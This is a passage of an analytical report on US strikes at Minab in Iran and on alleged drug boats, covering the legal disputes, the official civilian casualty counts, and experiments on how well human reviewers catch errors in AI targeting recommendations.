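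The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022. On 17 September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. A criminal conviction would need stronger proof, and the report is not legally binding, as the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes. The United States had not answered the mission's questions, and the mission had not seen the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry.

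The mission concluded from where the missiles landed that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or accidental damage from an attack on the base. It also found that the building was clearly identifiable as civilian. The United States had therefore aimed at a civilian building, but the mission still had to establish its state of mind in doing so.

The mission found that the Americans had fired "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which is recklessness. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as treating recklessness as enough to make the attack wilful. The mission therefore did not need to show that the Americans knew they were attacking a school. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target worse than negligence, which would mean that the Americans missed a risk they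 should have noticed. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports hall in Lamerd, where it counted 22 dead. Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

The White House replied that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said that it gave the report no credibility. Neither statement addressed the evidence. The better argument that the strike was a mistake rests on the preliminary inquiry, which found that officers had used outdated data while attacking the base next door. Some lawyers who oppose the war also doubt the mission's argument. A contributor to Opinio Juris calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and has "no doubt" that American forces committed war crimes, but finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026)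 describes the finding as one of reckless failure to verify the target and thinks that the mission could have said more to make its case.

Under Additional Protocol I, indiscriminate attacks include those "not directed at a specific military objective". A cruise missile aimed at one building that the attackers believe to be military does not easily fit that description. The mission's defenders could answer that a force has not directed an attack at a military objective if it has not tried to find out what the building is. But that reading could make almost any badly checked strike indiscriminate.

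The harder question is what the commanders were aware of. The best public evidence of recklessness is Cohen's report that they bypassed warnings, which the CNN sources described as covering possible targets in Iran generally. In the illustration above, each old entry had a 1% chance of being wrong, and few people would call that a substantial risk for a single strike. Over 1,000 such strikes, if the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one wrongly listed building is

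1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ > 99.99%

A commander who approves the whole list is almost certain to hit a civilian building somewhere, even though each attack looks safe on its own. War-crimes law mostly deals with particular attacks, so it is poorly suited to the risk created by approving a thousand at once. The real share of wrong entries is unknown, and the risk may have been much higher than 1% for a site in a town whose entry nobody had updated for ten years.

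A commander who makes a mistake can also be reckless, so calling the strike a mistake does not settle the legal question. The people who fired very likely did not know that the building was a school. Whether anyone was reckless depends on who saw the warnings, how specific they were and what those people said before overriding them. The inspector general who called the 2021 Kabul strike an honest mistake could point to a suicide bombing three days earlier and the fear of another. In Minab, no such emergency kept the military from checking a recent picture of the building before attacking it.

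### The missing review and the unpublished inquiry

A full battle damage assessment has three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. The military finished the first two stages for Minab within a week but had not ordered the third by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

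An American official told CNN that the Pentagon meant its separate inquiry to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have. The sources suspected that the decision had to do with a third-stage DIA assessment a year earlier, which had undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The sources' suspicion is plausible but unproven.

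The official's explanation also does not justify how Central Command handled what investigators learned. While its forces were still attacking Iran, it limited access to the interviews with service members involved in the strike to a handful of officers. If the database had put one school on the target list, it might have listed other schools as targets too, and the planners choosing the next targets had the most use for that information.

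A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept. The official said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to Hegseth to ask how the military was limiting civilian deaths in Iran and what part AI played in choosing targets. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had gone wrong (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 13 July 2026). Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right".

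The Pentagon admitted its mistake less than three weeks after the Kabul strike. As of mid-September 2026, more than six months after the Minab strike, the administration had not directly accepted responsibility or released the inquiry's findings, according to the Associated Press. It does not appear to have done either by early December.

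## The boat strikes, 2025–2026

The American campaign against alleged drug smugglers at sea began six months before the strike at Minab. The planners at Minab misjudged a building, whereas the dispute over the boat strikes is mostly about the people on board. By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). Outside tallies differ by a few deaths and depend heavily on the military's announcements. U.S. Southern Command (Southcom), which runs the campaign, said it could not publicly release a full list of strikes, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026).

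The Coast Guard has stopped smugglers in the same waters for decades. Its crews order a boat to halt, fire warning shots if it flees, shoot out the engines if necessary, then seize the cargo and arrest the people on board. Boarding lets them find out who is on the boat and what it carries, whereas a missile destroys most of that evidence. Between April and June 2026 the Coast Guard made 25 drug seizures, took nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 people. In the same period the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people. *Killing Spree*, a report by Isacson and Walsh (2026) for the human rights group WOLA, quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as arguing that stopping boats "doesn't work" because cartels budget for the losses.

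### Linking a boat to a group

In October 2025 Pentagon officials told members of Congress that they did not know the identities of everyone killed in the boat strikes. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman who attended a briefing, said the officials "just need to show a connection to a DTO or affiliate", according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*. A DTO is a "designated terrorist organization", one of 24 groups on a secret list.

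The CIA had already attacked people in Pakistan without knowing their names, but the boat campaign changed what makes someone a target. The military's secret targeting order reportedly requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board are members of a DTO or affiliated with one. In March 2026, General Francis Donovan, Southcom's commander, described what sounded like a stricter test to Congress, testifying that the military considers both what the people are doing and whether they are members of a listed group. His account is compatible with the October briefing only if the military can easily establish membership or affiliation for people whose identities it does not know.

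It seems to be very easy to count as an affiliate. Two officials who received classified briefings had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member could be enough. Jacobs said that the connection could be "as much as three hops away". If each person had 20 contacts whom nobody else in the chain knew, one member would have 20 contacts at one hop, 400 at two and 8,000 at three. Real contacts overlap, especially in a small port, so the total would be lower, but it could include most of the town.

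In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine revealed that the military used three secret criteria and that evidence of drugs on the boat was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul added that the presence of weapons was not one either. Intelligence about drugs may still help show a link to a group, but the military can apparently attack without it.

### What the route and speed can show

Southcom's announcement of its strike on 30 November 2026 is typical. It described a "go-fast vessel" on "established narco-trafficking routes" and cited "confirmed intelligence" that the boat was smuggling drugs, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). It called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but did not name them or give their nationalities. To get from such a boat to six combatants takes three inferences:

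| Inference | Evidence offered in public | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| The boat is smuggling drugs | Its route and type, and a statement that intelligence confirms it | Fishing, or carrying passengers or fuel |
| It is doing so for a listed group | The statement only | A local gang or an independent trader |
| Everyone on board is a member or affiliate | The statement only | A passenger, a hired hand or a trafficking victim |

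A boat's route and speed support only the first inference, and only weakly. Residents of the Colombian and Ecuadorian coasts told The New York Times that the speedboats of fishermen and traffickers often look the same, and both use the same waters.

The unpublished intelligence may be much better. Most of the officials and lawmakers who spoke to The Intercept for *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* believed that the boats were involved in some kind of illicit trade. The Coast Guard's record is a rough guide to how reliable such intelligence is. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, it found no contraband on about one in five of the boats it stopped on suspicion of smuggling. At that rate, about 16 of the 81 destroyed vessels would have been carrying no contraband. With an average of three deaths per vessel, about 50 people would have died on them.

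The real number could be lower, because the military may attack only when its intelligence is unusually strong, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them. But the one-in-five figure covers only the first inference. If each of the three were right 80% of the time, given that the ones before it were right, all three would hold for

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

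of the boats. The second and third values are invented for illustration, since the military has published nothing that would allow an estimate.

### Eleven people on 2 September 2025

The first strike shows how weak the third inference can be. On the night of 1 September, a 40-foot boat with four engines and 11 people on board left San Juan de Unare, on Venezuela's Paria Peninsula, probably heading for Trinidad. Hegseth and several officers watched it on live video. A secret American aircraft that looked civilian flew low enough for those on board to notice, and they turned back towards Venezuela. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, then ordered the attack.

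Two men survived, climbed onto a piece of the overturned hull and drifted for about 45 minutes. People who had heard Bradley's briefings to Congress told The Intercept that the men waved, apparently at the aircraft. Bradley consulted his military lawyer and ordered a second strike, which killed them. Two more missiles sank the wreckage.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual calls it "dishonorable and inhumane" to attack people left helpless by shipwreck. A US official said Bradley had not seen the waving as a "two-arm surrender", but a shipwrecked person does not have to surrender to be protected. The Pentagon said publicly that Bradley had acted "to ensure the boat was destroyed" (Olay, 2025, *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear*). US forces could have waited to destroy the capsized hull until the men had been rescued. One source said there were no other vessels in the area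 and no time pressure.

President Donald Trump announced that the dead were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang on the list. In later classified briefings, officials said one of the 11 was a DTO member and the other ten were affiliates. Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had verified all 11 identities. Many government sources disputed this, and two said the military knew some of the passengers only by an obvious alias.

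There should have been questions before the strike about who was on board, given the number of people. Boats of this kind usually carry drugs with a crew of two or three, and extra people take up space and fuel. At a classified briefing that autumn, someone asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, who oversees special operations for the Joint Staff, whether any of the dead could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he answered, according to two people who were there.

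Bennett acknowledged the possibility but did not say that the military had evidence of it. There is good reason to take it seriously, because the boat came from an area known for people smuggling, and one of the dead, Luis "Che" Martínez, had been jailed on trafficking charges after an earlier boat of his capsized, killing almost 25 people. The boat may have been carrying both cocaine and passengers, in which case the military would have been right that it was smuggling drugs but wrong about who some of the people aboard were.

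### The victims reporters have named

Journalists and relatives have identified only a small share of the dead. The largest effort, by the Latin American investigative centre El CLIP, had at least partly identified 20 people by May 2026. Some of those named in the press certainly worked in smuggling:

| Victim | What reporters and relatives say |
|---|---|
| Luis "Che" Martínez, 60, Venezuelan | A local crime boss who smuggled drugs and people |
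| Dushak Milovcic, 24, Venezuelan | Dropped out of the National Guard's academy and worked with smuggling gangs |
| Eduard Hidalgo, 46, Venezuelan | A fisherman who carried drugs several times; a friend says bosses forced him to continue |
| Alejandro Carranza, 42, Colombian | A fisherman who sometimes piloted other people's boats; the mother of three of his children says he never trafficked drugs |
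| Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, Trinidadian | Had been working in Venezuela and told their wives they were coming home |

Carranza may have been fishing, or someone may have hired him to pilot a boat carrying drugs, whether or not he knew about them. Joseph and Samaroo died on 14 October 2025 with four other people, and their relatives are suing the US government. People who know these routes told El CLIP that boats that carry drugs one way often carry passengers back. Joseph and Samaroo could therefore have been ordinary travellers even if the boat belonged to smugglers.

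The Associated Press spoke to people who knew nine of the dead from around Güiria, on the Paria Peninsula. Most of the nine were on their first or second trip as crew, for at least $500 each. They included labourers, a fisherman and a motorcycle taxi driver. In Mexico, residents of two coastal towns said eight local men who died in strikes on 16 February 2026 had been carrying petrol to traffickers. These men were helping the drug trade, but nothing published suggests they were fighting anyone.

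The named victims are not a representative sample, so their cases cannot show what share of the dead were innocent of smuggling. A passenger's relatives have more reason to talk to a reporter than a smuggler's relatives do, and families have reasons to play down what a dead man did. Gangs and governments also frighten witnesses into silence.

They do cast doubt on the link to listed groups, even where the smuggling is undisputed. No published account describes Martínez as a member of Tren de Aragua. An expert at InSight Crime, which studies organised crime, said the gangs in Martínez's state had driven Tren de Aragua out when it tried to move in.

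### Why the survivors went home

By mid-July 2026, according to Isacson and Walsh, 28 people had survived the first blast. The military killed two of them on 2 September, another 23 were never recovered, and American forces rescued three. The United States handed all three over to other countries, and none has faced charges. Officials told Congress that they lacked enough evidence to hold or try survivors. Adam Smith, a senior Democratic congressman, concluded that the military needed "less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them".

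An agency with sound intelligence may still drop a case to avoid exposing an informant or revealing which phones it can intercept. One official said that a minor smuggler would not be worth that exposure. This could explain why there were no trials. It does not fully explain the releases, because a country at war can usually detain enemy fighters without trying them. The survivor sent to Ecuador was free within hours. Officials there said that the Americans gave them no seized drugs, phone records or video that they could use to detain him.

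### The surveillance, and the question of Maven

The military had clear video of the first boat, and Bradley has testified that the National Security Agency was heavily involved in the campaign. Outside analysts have identified infrared cameras and Reaper drones from footage of later strikes. By mid-2026, a squadron of maritime patrol aircraft was supporting the operation. Infrared video can show how many people are on a boat and whether they are handling cargo. Intercepted calls could connect one of them to a gang, but would reveal little about a passenger who never used a monitored phone.

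No one has confirmed whether software helped to choose the boats. The Substack writer theiceman, in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, found a Palantir product sheet that lists Southcom as a user of the Maven Smart System. A former Southcom adviser said the command had once used Maven to find a drug boat, which a crew then boarded. When asked about the strikes, Southcom refused to discuss its tools. A source said Special Operations Command, whose forces carried out the first strike, was adamant that it had not used Maven.

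In March 2026, a senator asked Donovan to promise not to use AI in decisions to use lethal force. He replied that in the previous night's targeting "there were only humans involved", and that "the data was helping us make decisions". Both statements could be true even if software had found the boat and supplied the data.

Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for whistleblowers, argues that the "unrelenting tempo" of the strikes points to AI. But 81 vessels in 15 months is about one every five or six days, which human analysts could manage. Radack makes a better argument that finding small boats in a huge area of sea is the kind of task Maven was built for, though detecting a boat would not identify anyone on it.

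Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general is evaluating whether the strikes followed the six-phase targeting cycle. A separate evaluation covers how Southcom processes its surveillance. These evaluations may show whether staff followed the rules, but if the rules treat everyone on board as a target, a strike can comply with them and still kill a passenger.

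### The administration's legal case

The legal case depends on a classified Justice Department opinion that officials signed only after the first strike. Press accounts describe its main steps as follows:

1. The United States is in a "non-international armed conflict", a war between a state and armed groups, with the organisations on the list.
2. These groups sell drugs to pay for violence against the United States and its allies, so the cocaine is a military target.
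3. Anyone who dies with the cocaine is an enemy casualty, or collateral damage if he is a civilian.
4. The strikes are not "hostilities" under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, which sets a 60-day limit, because they put no American troops in danger. Congress therefore need not approve them.

Officials also invoke the president's powers as commander in chief and the country's right to self-defence. The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said the strikes were lawful under American and international law and that lawyers throughout the chain of command had approved them. But Southcom's top military lawyer, Colonel Paul Meagher, reportedly raised concerns before the strikes began, and more senior officials overruled him.

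The most important question is whether an armed conflict exists. For a state to be in an armed conflict with an organised group, the violence between them must be sustained and intense. Critics point out that the cartels have not fought a sustained campaign against American forces, and that most of them use violence to protect their profits rather than using profits to fund a war. If there is no armed conflict, the people on the boats are criminal suspects. In that case, better intelligence would not make the strikes legal, because human rights law allows a state to kill a suspect only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, took this view in October 2025, and many American legal experts call the killings murder.

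Even if there were a war, the argument would have a gap, because civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in hostilities, and moving goods that earn money for an armed group falls far short of that. In a published legal opinion on the January 2026 raid in Venezuela, the Justice Department argued that people who assist "war-sustaining" activities can be targets. By that standard, a great many people in any economy that funds a war could be targets. The killing of the two shipwrecked men is even harder to defend, since neither the laws of war nor human rights law would allow it.

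Critics also object that the administration claims to be at war to justify the killings but denies that it is engaged in hostilities to avoid asking Congress. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the two terms come from different laws and need not mean the same thing. But the two claims together would let a president kill people under the rules of war indefinitely without asking Congress, as long as those people could not shoot back. Congress has so far not stopped the strikes. In late 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end them, and the House voted 216 to 210 against another.

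### No civilians at sea, 153 in Yemen

In August 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, sent Congress its annual report on civilian casualties. The department assessed that its operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. None of those deaths were from the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that the strikes killed more than 120 people that year.

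The zero follows from how the military classifies the dead. Southcom told The Intercept that everyone killed was "an affiliated member" of a listed group, and the administration treats such people as combatants. In that case,

civilian deaths = people killed − people classed as combatants = 0

for every strike, whoever was on the boat. The count would be the same if half the dead had been passengers, so it is not evidence that the targeting was accurate.

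Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon counts civilian harm only when it is "more likely than not", and Bennett's "they could be" may not meet that standard. But reviewers would need evidence about the individual passengers to apply it, and officials had already told Congress that they did not know who many of them were. Southcom's blanket statement makes classification the more likely cause. Later evidence is unlikely to correct the classification, because so little remains at sea to examine. By the end of June 2026, the Coast Guard had searched after ten strikes and recovered one survivor and two bodies.

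The Yemen figure is different because the Pentagon did look for civilians among the dead. It covers three strikes in April 2025, during a campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. The strikes killed five people near the capital, Sanaa; 80 at the Ras Isa fuel port; and 68 at a migrant detention centre near the city of Saada. Reviewers used intelligence, imagery and public reports but did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site.

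The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air strikes there, counted at least 238 civilian deaths in the same campaign. The Costs of War project at Brown University counted 208 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The official figure is 64% of the first count and 74% of the second. It is much closer to the independent counts than in the war on Islamic State, when the coalition accepted less than a fifth of even Airwars' lowest estimate. The gap may narrow further, because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026 (Singh and Ali, 2026, *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, official says*). However, all the deaths it has accepted come from three strikes, two of which were so deadly that they would have been hard to miss.

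Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls the report's language about protecting civilians a facade. The count of civilian deaths in Yemen is a real admission, but it is hard to reconcile with the count of zero at sea. Central Command said it bombed the port of Ras Isa to cut off the Houthis' fuel and the revenue they earned from it, according to an August 2026 Associated Press report. The Pentagon nevertheless accepted that 80 of the people killed there were civilians. A man unloading fuel at the port was helping to fund an armed group at least as directly as a fisherman paid $500 to crew a drug boat.

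## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

When senators or reporters ask about targeting software, commanders usually answer that a person approves every strike. General Donovan said much the same about the boat strikes, and Admiral Cooper about the war with Iran. In the same statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Cooper also said that AI can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. That speed may leave a person less time to notice a mistake. Several experiments have measured how often people notice.

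### Cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct military test. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After most first answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

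The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials in which the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
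| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Background in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The error rates come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide. The second row is the most useful, because about half the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The researchers estimate that a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than those of someone in the public sample, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

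The cadets knew more about AI than the public, were better at the task and were less inclined to think AI more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but they did not test this. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' greater skill and knowledge of AI do not explain the gap. The cadets were also volunteers at an American academy who took the test three years after the public did.

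The third row needs more caution. The researchers interpret it as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice, and write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets, with five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per round, should have received advice in about 524 trials, whether or not they already agreed with it. The researchers counted 516, so they appear to have included trials in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The same problem would make the rates of following wrong advice look too low, but it does not undermine the comparison because the cadets, judging by their practice scores, started with more correct answers and still abandoned fewer of them.

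The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so a change was not necessarily a mistake. Few participants scored near the top of the scale. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make soldiers trust it more without making them better at judging it.

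### Advice at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. Their participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

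| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These reversals include changes from wrong first answers as well as from correct ones. The first experiment's figures imply that participants abandoned about half of their correct answers when the robot disagreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box, people changed their minds 65% of the time.

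Participants had no way to look at the symbol again and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Under those conditions, deferring can be reasonable. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, independently. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

(0.80 × 0.28) / (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) = 61%

The participants wrongly believed that the robot was competent, although it had told them it could be wrong. An intelligence officer who is told that a system is 90% accurate, and cannot check, has an even better reason to defer to it.

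### Scores, explanations and time limits

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

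Displaying the software's confidence can change how similar faces look to people. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a suspect's face beside three similar-looking candidates, none of them the suspect. Each candidate had a random confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point similarity scale, faces scored 98 received an average rating of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for those scored 90 and 3.2 for those scored 84. The scores did not affect whom people picked, but about three-quarters of participants wrongly picked someone. In a second task, participants most often chose the candidate with a supposed record of similar crimes. A note that a man is a "known militant" may therefore sway a reviewer more than a confidence score does.

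Several experiments found that explanations of an AI's advice did not help people reject bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI largely in trials where it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound better supported without giving the reviewer any new evidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that observed accuracy influences whether people accept advice more than stated confidence does. Reviewers in war often cannot observe accuracy, because a mistaken strike may be recorded as an enemy killed.

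The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. A time limit did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and increased the size of the resulting errors. It may also matter whether people have time before or after they see the advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

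### When a review adds information

Suppose software recommends 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors and approves everything else removes two, which leaves eight wrong targets among 98. One who catches 80% leaves two among 92. Reviewers also reject correct recommendations, so the share of approved targets that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

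where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *r* is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects.

| Errors caught | Correct ones rejected | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 98 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 80% | 0% | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 8 | 10.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 74 | 2 | 2.7% |

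In the third row, the reviewer rejects a fifth of the software's correct identifications and a fifth of its wrong ones, so the approved list is no more accurate than the software's. Rejecting a fifth at random would have worked as well. There are fewer wrong strikes only because the reviewer approves fewer strikes overall.

If a reviewer wrongly rejects a target, a fighter may escape and kill someone later. But the reviewer can often ask for more evidence before approving a strike, which can't be undone. Rejecting the machine's output can also kill civilians directly. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under stress.

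As with Maven, a larger number of targets can cancel the benefit of human review. If the error rate stays at 10%, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in 1,000 recommendations still approves 20 wrong ones, twice as many as if nobody had reviewed the original 100 recommendations.

To do better than chance, a reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use, or used badly. Someone who rereads the same phone records is likely to make the same mistake. A recent photograph of the school in Minab would have revealed the error there at once. The reviewer also needs time to examine that evidence. Spending 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would have taken 60 people about five weeks, which is a lot of work but feasible for a large army.

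Evidence and time are of little use to a reviewer who lacks the authority to refuse. The American aid official who objected to the 2016 strike in Mosul did not have that authority. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that when a workplace rewards speed over checking, a person can take part in the process without having any real control. Analysts in such a workplace may learn not to refuse even when they are formally allowed to.

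### From the laboratory to war

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs. Professional analysts might therefore do better than Holbrook's participants, though the radiologists were also experts and did badly.

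Checking the machine's advice is harder in war for other reasons too. The laboratory advice was often wrong, which gave people a chance to become suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found more errors of this kind when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets could also compare each aircraft with a guide, but no guide shows whether a man belongs to an armed group.

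Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but also deferred more to wrong advice, though the increase in deference was only a trend. Fatigue may matter too. In a simulated search for undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, and the target-cuing software did not improve detection even when participants were alert (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*).

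*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real working conditions. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command post with a robot or human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets moved towards that option, about half of those with each type of adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the movement may have come from being asked again. The result does suggest that advice can affect how many civilian deaths an officer will accept, as well as who the officer thinks is a target.

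None of these experiments fully tests what reportedly happened at Minab, where staff expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence and it did not. Kahn's design let participants follow bad advice, but it never put them in a situation where the software failed to warn them of a problem. The experiments also mostly test people deciding alone, without a commander demanding more targets.

These studies make it very likely that human reviewers approve a substantial share of a machine's errors when they cannot check them. They do not provide a rate that anyone could apply to Lavender or Maven. An army could measure its own rate by adding known errors to the recommendations in realistic exercises and counting how many its reviewers catch.

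### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends a target on a screen does not launch anything, so most of it falls outside the directive, even if a person approves the recommendation within seconds. Software built into a weapon can still be covered as part of that weapon.

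Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this omission rests on the mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment because it only informs the decision. The experiments support their argument, since people often changed correct answers they were free to keep.

Commanders who use recommendation software must still follow the law of war, including the duty to verify targets, and the Pentagon has a general policy on responsible AI. But *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's software purchasing rules include no fixed check, before a targeting programme moves into development, that human oversight of the system will work.

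International commitments are similarly general. A US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against this bias. Neither passage sets a minimum review time or an acceptable rate of missed errors.

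President Trump has ordered an update of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast without considering the consequences. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. For recommendation software, whether to remove or narrow the exclusion matters more than how the definitions are revised, because a better definition of an autonomous weapon would still leave out a program that only gives advice.

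### Proposals and objections

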